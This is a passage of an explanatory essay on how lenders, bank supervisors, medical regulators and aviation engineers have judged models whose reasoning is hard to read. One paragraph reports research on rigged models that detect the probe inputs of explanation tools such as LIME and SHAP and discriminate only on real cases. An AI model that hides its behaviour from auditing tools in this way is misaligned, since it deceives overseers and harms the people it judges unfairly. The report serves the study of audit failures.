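The official commentary on Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve publishes, applies the same law to loan officers and scoring systems. A lender that rejects an applicant has to name the main factors and can't just write that the score was too low. Lenders name these factors with reason codes, which are standard statements such as "balances too high compared with credit limits".

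With a scorecard the calculation is easy. Suppose a lender requires 160 points and an applicant gets 105:

| Factor | Applicant's record | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 60% of limit | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| Oldest account | 2 years | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Late payments | One | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Recent applications for credit | One | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | | 105 | 230 | 125 |

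The lender ranks the factors by points lost, so it gives card balances as the first reason, followed by the short credit history and the late payment. Each reason accurately describes how the lender reached the score.

The order still depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant with an average instead of the maximum, such as the average for people who barely passed, and accepts other methods that give similar results. Suppose people who barely passed averaged 38 points for balances, 27 for their oldest account, 70 for late payments and 25 for recent applications. This applicant falls short of those averages by 18, 12, 25 and 0 points, so the late payment moves from third place to first.

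Applicants also can't learn from the reasons what would be enough for approval. Paying off the card balances would bring this applicant to 150 points, still 10 short, and the lender doesn't have to disclose that.

### Why card companies could use neural networks

Card issuers accepted a much less readable model for detecting fraud. In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, which scored card transactions with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable values that a computer sets by working through examples. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly reported in 1994 that a similar network, tested on two months of a card issuer's account activity, found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the issuer's written rules, with far fewer false alarms.

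US law makes this easier, because refusing a single purchase at the checkout generally doesn't count as "adverse action" under Regulation B, so the issuer doesn't have to give written reasons. Mistakes also do less harm and are easier to discover. Someone refused a mortgage may never find out that the model was wrong, but a customer whose card stops working usually calls the bank, which can unblock the card the same day and record the false alarm for the next version of the model.

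HNC produced reason codes anyway, because the bank's staff needed to know what to look into. Its patent describes a way to list the variables that contributed most to a fraud score. The codes had to be useful to an investigator, which is a lower standard than justifying a refusal to the person refused.

### When the score is not a sum of points

Each factor in a scorecard has its own points, so a lender can say exactly how much each one cost. Many newer models let factors affect one another. Suppose a late payment alone costs 10 points and high balances alone cost 20, but the two together cost 90. A short credit history costs 30 in every case. An applicant with all three problems loses 120 points, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the blame:

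| Method | High balances | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each problem to a clean record | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Remove each problem from this applicant's record | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Add the problems in every possible order and average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The short history is the top reason under the first method and the last under the other two. The third method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. A popular tool, SHAP, estimates it for models with many factors. Another popular tool, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behavior near one applicant.

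Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six such methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using credit records among other data, and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. People mostly settled them by personal preference or rules of thumb.

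Developers can also rig the explanations of a model's decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race, but LIME and SHAP, two tools for explaining models, attributed the decisions to harmless factors. Both tools work by feeding a model many artificial cases. The rigged models detected these cases and discriminated only on real ones.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded that lenders and courts should not use models that need this kind of explanation. She pointed out that an explanation can't match the model perfectly, or it would be the model. If an explanation is right for 90 percent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and nobody knows who they are. She also disputed the usual defense of complicated models,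 that they are more accurate. She found that a carefully built simple model usually does about as well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's payment record.

Some direct evidence for this comes from lending. In 2018 Fair and Isaac's company, by then called FICO, released data on about 10,000 home-equity borrowers and challenged researchers to explain a black-box model. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best black-box models.

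The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) that requiring fully transparent models wastes useful information when the best predictor is complicated. They would allow complex models and have regulators design audits for the particular harm they want to prevent. Other researchers doubt that being able to read a model helps much. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

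Rudin seems to have the better case on ordinary credit decisions, because the loss of accuracy is small and the law requires lenders to give true reasons. Her argument is weaker for fraud detection, where patterns change quickly and the gain over written rules was large.

### What US law requires now

The act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, so that duty still applies, but regulators have removed several related rules and documents. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a circular about complex algorithms. Under the circular, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group,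 counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains in NCLC (2025) how lawyers can still use them in lawsuits.

A larger change followed in 2026, when a new rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under this test, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that Regulation B had referred to the test since 1977.

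The effects test let anyone with the figures check a model by comparing approval rates, without having to read or understand it. The remaining protection is mainly a ban on treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Such treatment is hard to show when nobody wrote the rule that the model follows. The CFPB argues that the act never allowed the effects test. Brad Lipton, a former senior official there, called the change "an open invitation" to discriminate, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

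Lenders may keep testing anyway. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises them not to scrap their programs yet, partly because private plaintiffs may still try to bring such claims under the act.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank that trades stocks, bonds and currencies needs capital to absorb its losses. In the 1990s many large banks began to estimate those losses with a measure called value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

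Many banks calculate VaR from past market data. The bank takes its current holdings, works out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 trading days, and sorts the results. The tenth-worst result is its VaR. The idea is simple, but a supervisor could not check such a model by reading it. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) notes that a large bank could have several million positions, each of which the model has to link to market prices.

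The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading economies, decided to let banks use their own models and to judge the results. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the test. Each day the bank compares its VaR with its actual gain or loss. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception, and the supervisor counts the exceptions over one year, about 250 trading days.

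A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, with some variation due to luck. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

```
P(k) = (250 choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)
```

For k = 0 this gives 8.1 percent. Adding the chances for 0 to 4 gives 89.2 percent, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11 percent of years. The committee divided the results into three zones and required more capital as exceptions increased. The last column is for a faulty model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should:

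| Exceptions | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The faulty model has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. No cutoff solves this, because a stricter one would penalize more banks with good models. A longer test would distinguish faulty models from good ones more reliably, as it does for reactors and aircraft, but over several years the markets and the bank's holdings change.

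The committee set the penalties to correct the likely error. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, the faulty model's VaR is too small by a factor of about 1.14. Five exceptions raised the multiplier from 3 to 3.4, which roughly makes up for that error. A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the penalty only by proving that its model was sound. In the red zone the penalty was nearly automatic, although the committee allowed for a rare exemption after a sudden, lasting change in markets.

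### What happened in 2007 and 2008

In the summer of 2007 the market for US mortgage securities began to collapse. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, gives the third-quarter counts for several banks, and UBS and Deutsche Bank published annual figures:

| Bank | Period | Confidence level | Exceptions | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2007 | 99% | 29 | 2 to 3 |
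| UBS | 2008 | 99% | 50 | 2 to 3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2007 | 99% | 12 | 2 to 3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2008 | 99% | 35 | 2 to 3 |
| Credit Suisse | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 10 | About 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 5 | About 3 |

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) notes that UBS's 16 exceptions in that quarter were its first since 1998. A correct model should have produced about 20 over those eight years. The lack of exceptions was therefore a sign that the model was wrong, but the Basel test penalized banks only for having too many.

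UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007. One cause was its model, which, as Jorion explains, assumed that mortgage securities with the top credit rating, AAA, would behave like AAA corporate bonds. These securities were safe only as long as house prices held up. Someone who knew the market could have questioned that assumption by reading a description of the model, but backtesting could not reveal the problem until prices fell.

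The models also adjusted slowly. UBS's *Registration Document* (2009) describes a model that used five years of market history, or about 1,250 trading days. The VaR was the loss at the one-percent point, roughly the thirteenth-worst day, so about a dozen terrible days had to pass in a new crisis before the VaR reflected losses of that size.

UBS's 50 exceptions in 2008 don't include its worst holdings, the mortgage positions that were hardest to sell. In January the bank had moved these out of the VaR calculation and put them under separate limits. This was a sensible way to control them, but the 2007 and 2008 counts therefore covered different portfolios.

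In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) used confidential daily figures from five large US banks. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR), and their average VaR was about twice as large as necessary. One reason was that they counted fees as trading income, which hid some losses. During the crisis, exceptions rose to between 2.7 and 4 percent of days at three banks, and to 5 and 10 percent at the other two. Most exceptions came in clusters, although the Basel calculation assumes that each day is independent.

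Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that were statistically consistent with 1 percent, because their models overstated risk in the good years and understated it in the bad ones. A bank could thus have passed a test covering many years even though its model failed in the bad years, when it was most needed.

O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a simple statistical model that used only a bank's past daily profits and losses, with no data on its holdings, and gave more weight to recent swings. During the crisis this model had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and those exceptions didn't cluster. The banks' more elaborate models had advantages, such as showing where a risk came from, but they did worse on the one measure regulators used because they updated slowly.

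The backtest identified bad models quickly and beyond reasonable doubt in 2007, but by then the banks already owned the securities. *Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, observes that regulators had treated exceptions as an early warning but could not predict from them which banks would get into trouble. A count of exceptions also ignores their size, so a loss slightly above the VaR counts the same as one that ruins the bank.

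### What regulators added

In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second VaR based on a year of severe market stress, such as 2008, and to hold capital for both. After that, a calm period reduced the capital requirement less than before.

In rules it completed in 2019, the committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall for setting capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, so it reflects the size of extreme losses. It is harder to estimate than VaR, though, and the version that O'Brien and Szerszen tried was too low during the crisis.

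The Basel Committee kept VaR for backtesting and extended the test to individual trading desks, as its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* describes. In a bankwide total, one desk's gains can hide another's losses. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level must switch from its own model to a standard formula.

The committee also limited how much a bank can gain from using its own model. Under a rule agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk figure can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. This floor is somewhat like the simple backup system at Sizewell B, in that it is cruder than the main system but doesn't depend on anyone judging the complicated model correctly. Banks complain that the floor makes them hold too much capital against safe assets, and several governments have delayed parts of the 2017 package.

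Stress tests need good judgment too. Deutsche Bank updated its stress scenarios during 2008 but still underestimated some of the market moves later that year, as it admitted in its annual reports (extracts collected in Deutsche Bank, 2019). The bank had only one exception in 2009, after it had improved the model and markets had calmed down.

### Who is allowed to say that a model is wrong?

US regulators wanted banks to question their models before losses exposed the faults. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered all kinds of bank models, including credit scores. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted it.

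Regulators mainly demanded "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains that these people need incentives, competence and influence, so they should be separate from the model's developers, understand the mathematics, and have enough authority that managers act on what they find. The guidance did not leave this challenge to the traders and managers who use a model, because people seldom question a result that benefits them. It brought back a form of reading by requiring reviewers to examine the model's assumptions and data as well as its results.

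An early test of the guidance went badly. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office introduced a new VaR model that cut its reported risk by about half, and the bank's reviewers approved it. The office then lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in the London Whale affair. According to the bank's own 2013 report, a spreadsheet mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. Anyone who read the formula carefully could have found the mistake. The bank also reported signs that the reviewers had hurried because the office wanted a quick approval. The reviewers seem to have lacked the influence that the guidance called for.

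On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and standing. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. It also accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

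The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also rescinded guidance from 1997 on how examiners should review credit scoring models.

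The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. For now, each bank has to choose its own controls for them. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including these two kinds.

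## What did medicine ask of software whose reasoning it could not follow?

Bank supervisors judged trading models mainly by what happened once banks were using them. Drug regulators judge a drug mostly before it goes on sale, and they don't insist on knowing how it works. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not to explain why. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady people's moods for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps.

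Medicine could therefore already use trials to judge software whose reasoning nobody could follow. Some of this software went through a good trial, but some spread to hundreds of hospitals without one.

### If doctors accept lithium, why not a black box?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge such software the way they judge drugs. He says people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a thicker beam, because engineers know nearly all the important factors that affect a bridge.

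London next argues that doctors rarely have this kind of knowledge. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had some theory behind it. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge is so patchy, a careful test of whether something works is a better reason to trust it than an account of why it should.

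He adds that doctors' own judgment is hard to inspect too. An experienced doctor often can't say exactly how she weighed a patient's age against his other illnesses. And if a hospital chooses a less accurate program because people can follow its reasoning, some patients will suffer from diseases that the more accurate one would have found. This last argument applies only if readable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes.

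London wants regulators to approve a program only for the specific task it was tested on, to require a comparison with ordinary care, and to keep checking the program afterwards.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that doctors who can't explain a decision can't give patients effective and respectful care. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose results the doctor can confirm independently. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources. The second objection seems stronger. A doctor can tell a patient that lithium works in trials, and most patients will accept that. But someone denied a place in intensive care has a complaint that accuracy doesn't answer, much like a borrower refused a loan.

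A well-known pneumonia case also counts against London's argument. Researchers were training models to predict which patients would die, and the models rated people with asthma as safer than average. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment. London answers, fairly, that nobody had validated the model for that decision. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading a simpler model fitted to the same data. Testing the predictions against past records would have missed it, because the predictions matched the records.

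An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a program's answers depend on the make of the scanner, the way nurses fill in records and the treatment patients already receive. These vary between hospitals and change over time, and the vendor can change the program as well. London recommends testing on data from several settings and repeating the tests later. That would help, but a software trial would probably still go out of date much sooner than a good drug trial, which can support decades of prescriptions.

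### The software that marked mammograms

Radiologists who screen healthy women with mammograms, or breast X-rays, miss some cancers that are visible on the film. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer system to help find such cancers. It scanned the film, used neural networks to tell possible tumors from normal tissue, and marked suspicious spots on a screen. The FDA's advisory panel had endorsed it unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

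The radiologist was supposed to read the films unaided first, then turn on the device's marks and look again at the marked places. FDA (1998) announced that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The figures came from the manufacturer's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) drew on 427 earlier mammograms of women in whom a later screening had found cancer. Radiologists who reviewed these mammograms blind judged that 115 of them should have led to a recall for more tests. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77 percent. If radiologists had acted on all those marks, the share of cancers they missed would have fallen from 21 percent to about 5 percent. The rate at which 14 radiologists recalled women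 did not increase significantly after the software arrived.

The ImageChecker system cost $179,500. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

By 2001, radiologists were using computer-aided detection software on less than 5 percent of US screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare increased the payment. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and how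 the software performed in ordinary clinics.

### What happened in ordinary clinics

The first large study of everyday use appeared in 2007. Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues matched 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities with cancer registries to see which women developed cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare their results before and after.

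Lehman and colleagues used a similar method on 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, which 271 radiologists had read. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

| | Fenton's team, before | Fenton's team, after | Lehman and colleagues, without software | Lehman and colleagues, with software |
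|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study the software clearly led to more false alarms, and biopsies rose by about 20 percent. The gain in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the women with cancer had gone to a facility already using the software. Radiologists were also still learning to use it.

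Other researchers got better results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet, in which the software helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) presents a British trial of 31,057 women, in which one radiologist using newer software found almost the same number of cancers as two radiologists.

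Lehman and colleagues had far more data than Fenton's team and found no benefit on any measure of accuracy, even when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes worked with the software and sometimes without it, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues caution against relying too much on this subgroup result, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult cases. But after 17 years on the market, the software still had no clear benefit in American clinics, and it cost more than $400 million a year.

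In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to end the coverage and to hold back broad spending on new medical technologies until large studies showed they worked in practice. From 2017, the standard billing codes for mammograms included the CAD software, so clinics could no longer charge extra for it.

### Why the first evidence misled

Burhenne found that the program marked 77 percent of missed cancers, but a radiologist still had to act on each mark. Lehman and colleagues consider the most hopeful case, in which the software reveals one extra cancer among 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to pick out that one correct mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

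Many early tests also used a far higher share of cancers than a radiologist normally sees. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them cancers. With the software, they recognized cancer in 42.1 percent of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2 percent, but they also recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy cases, up from 16.9 percent. That was about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found in the test, which seems worthwhile.

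In real screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. If the rates changed by the same amounts, the software would find one more cancer for every 2,000 women screened and cause about 140 more false alarms. Fenton's team estimated the actual figure at about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found.

The software may also have made some radiologists less careful. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible tumor abnormal when the software had not marked it. The approved instructions were meant to prevent this by having the radiologist read the films first, but nobody could enforce them in a busy clinic.

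Reading the neural network would not have revealed any of these problems, because they arose from how people used the marks. A large trial in ordinary clinics could have exposed them before the software spread. In 2020 the FDA moved such software into a less strict class of device. The current rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires makers to show that a device improves radiologists' performance in its intended population. Makers can still do this with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a chosen set of images.

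### The Swedish trial

Newer software did get a large trial, called MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious findings, as the older software had.

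Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which turn up between screenings after a normal result. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but the difference could be due to chance, since the true result could plausibly lie anywhere between 35 percent fewer and 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more, so the trial showed that AI screening was not appreciably worse, which is less than AusDoc claimed in its headline.

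The clearer gain was in radiologists' time. AI cut their reading workload by 44 percent without causing more false alarms, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 73.8 percent without AI (262 of 355) and 80.5 percent with it (338 of 420). Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared between screenings (82 against 93), so the rise came mostly from the extra detections. Some of the other 65 cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have needed treatment, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

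MASAI is still much better evidence than ImageChecker had in 1998. It tested radiologists and software together in a real screening program, against a demanding standard. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI for screening. In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

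### A diagnosis without a doctor

ImageChecker left the decision to a radiologist. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in the United States to make a diagnosis by itself. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

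The trial behind the approval enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before it began, the developers froze the software and set the pass marks at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The clinics' staff, who had no experience photographing eyes, received a few hours of training. Experts at an independent center then assessed the same patients from more detailed images.

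Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could analyze, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. It passed, though it missed about one in eight people with the disease. The trial measured agreement with experts and did not track whether fewer patients went blind. But it had the intended users operate the finished product, much as London recommended. The company also accepted legal responsibility for the software's mistakes, so someone was accountable even though no doctor had made the diagnosis.

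### The sepsis alarm that nobody had tested from outside

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, offered its customers a model that warned when a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although no independent trial of it had been published and the FDA had not reviewed it.

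In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or about two thirds. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. An alarm is most useful when doctors have failed to give antibiotics in time, and that was true of only 183 of the cases the model caught.

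Epic objected that the hospital should have adjusted the model to its own patients. That may be right, but if so, hospitals could not use the company's earlier, more favorable results to predict how well the model would work for them. The hospital had already switched the alarms off in April 2020, when COVID patients set off too many. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data.

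The model was fairly simple. It added up weighted facts about the patient, much like a credit scorecard, but Epic kept the details private. One of those facts was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. If Epic had published the details, an outside reader could have questioned this before any hospital turned the alarm on.

### When software has to face the FDA

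The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a program must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyze medical images or certain kinds of signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than having to rely mainly on the program. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the suggestion can qualify. ImageChecker and IDx-DR are not exempt because they analyze images.

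The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in 2022. It expected the software to explain its logic and data in plain language, and it refused the exemption to software for urgent decisions because a doctor would have no time to review its recommendations. It gave software that warns of sepsis as an example of what it would regulate. The agency had also expected exempt software to offer more than one option, but as of January 2026 it no longer intends to enforce this when only one option makes medical sense and the doctor can still review the basis for it.

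Under the act, a doctor's ability to inspect a recommendation can replace the FDA's review. This is reasonable for a program that repeats a published guideline. It is riskier for a statistical model, because a doctor who can review the reasons may not have time to, or may overlook a large mistake, as people did in the apartment-price experiments.

Software that does need authorization has become common. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Makers got the great majority authorized by showing that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a prospective trial.

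Once a device is authorized, its maker normally needs a new review before changing it significantly. This requirement is poorly suited to software that improves as it learns from more data. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan must state what the maker may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might get permission to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version without another review, provided it still meets the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a fresh set of patients. But the software may get worse without any update if a hospital changes how it keeps its records, and the hospital has to notice that itself.

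## How were computed and learned controllers allowed into aircraft and cars?

The University of Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alarm when there were too many false alerts, but software that flies an aircraft or drives a car may have only a second or two to act, and a mistake can kill people before anyone overrides it. In a 1998 report on nuclear safety, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in systems that had to be highly reliable. They warned that the networks could behave unpredictably and that the people using or maintaining them would struggle to understand the implications, but by 2006 NASA was flying one in a fighter jet.

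### A neural network in an F-15

NASA wanted to know whether a neural network could help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. The control system on its heavily modified F-15 constantly compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal aircraft. The network had no information about what had gone wrong, but when the two motions differed too much, it adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, up to 80 times a second until the difference shrank.

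The engineers limited the harm the network could do. They ran it on a separate research computer, with limits and safety monitors in the flight-critical computers. They also capped the network's weights and set it to ignore small errors.

In one series of flights, the control system held the left half of the horizontal tail still to imitate a jam. Moving the stick forward or back then produced more roll than pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the network generally improved the pitch response. But one of the two pilots unintentionally rocked the aircraft from side to side while trying to correct its roll. The network also had less to fix than the engineers had expected, because the pilots soon learned to fly with the jammed tail.

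This network was small enough for the engineers to explain the rocking from its weights. One weight, which fed roll into the pitch control, caused most of the trouble. Increasing another weight would have corrected it, but the network never did so because the rolling errors were below its threshold. A lower threshold might have made it react to every slight disturbance.

In other flights, the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network improved the stability margins, but that its weights kept changing as the pilot maneuvered. Changing weights are a serious problem for certification because the controller could turn into an untested version of itself during a flight.

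### Replacing hand-written rules with a table

ACAS X, a system for preventing midair collisions, has come much closer to everyday use, partly because it stays the same from one flight to the next. Its predecessor, TCAS, flies on all large passenger and cargo aircraft and follows rules experts wrote by hand. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep flying straight, and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it calculates what would happen if the pilot began to climb or descend after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest maneuver that gives enough.

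Experts could read these rules and their many special cases for sensor errors and slow pilots, but the rules still failed in some situations. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. TCAS did not reverse the second crew's instruction, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write that a later modification dealt with this situation, but that TCAS needed a fundamental redesign to become more robust in general.

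To build ACAS X, people describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculates the best action for every situation.

Suppose two aircraft are flying toward each other and will pass in three steps. Only their difference in height, measured in levels, matters. If they are at the same height when they pass, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Each step with a command to climb or descend carries a penalty of 5, because commands disrupt the flight. Without a command, the aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.8 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.1 each. A command moves it one level in the commanded direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect.

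The computer works backward from the last step. With one step left and both aircraft at the same height, silence has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 100 = 80. A command has an expected penalty of 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25, so the computer chooses the command and records 25 for that state. If the aircraft are one level apart, the expected penalty is 10 for silence and 5 for a command to move away. With two steps left, the computer reuses these results. At the same height, the expected penalty is now 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 14 for a command and 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21 for silence.

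| Steps left | Height difference | Cost of silence | Cost of a command | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80 | 25 | Command |
| 1 | One level | 10 | 5 | Command |
| 2 | None | 21 | 14 | Command |
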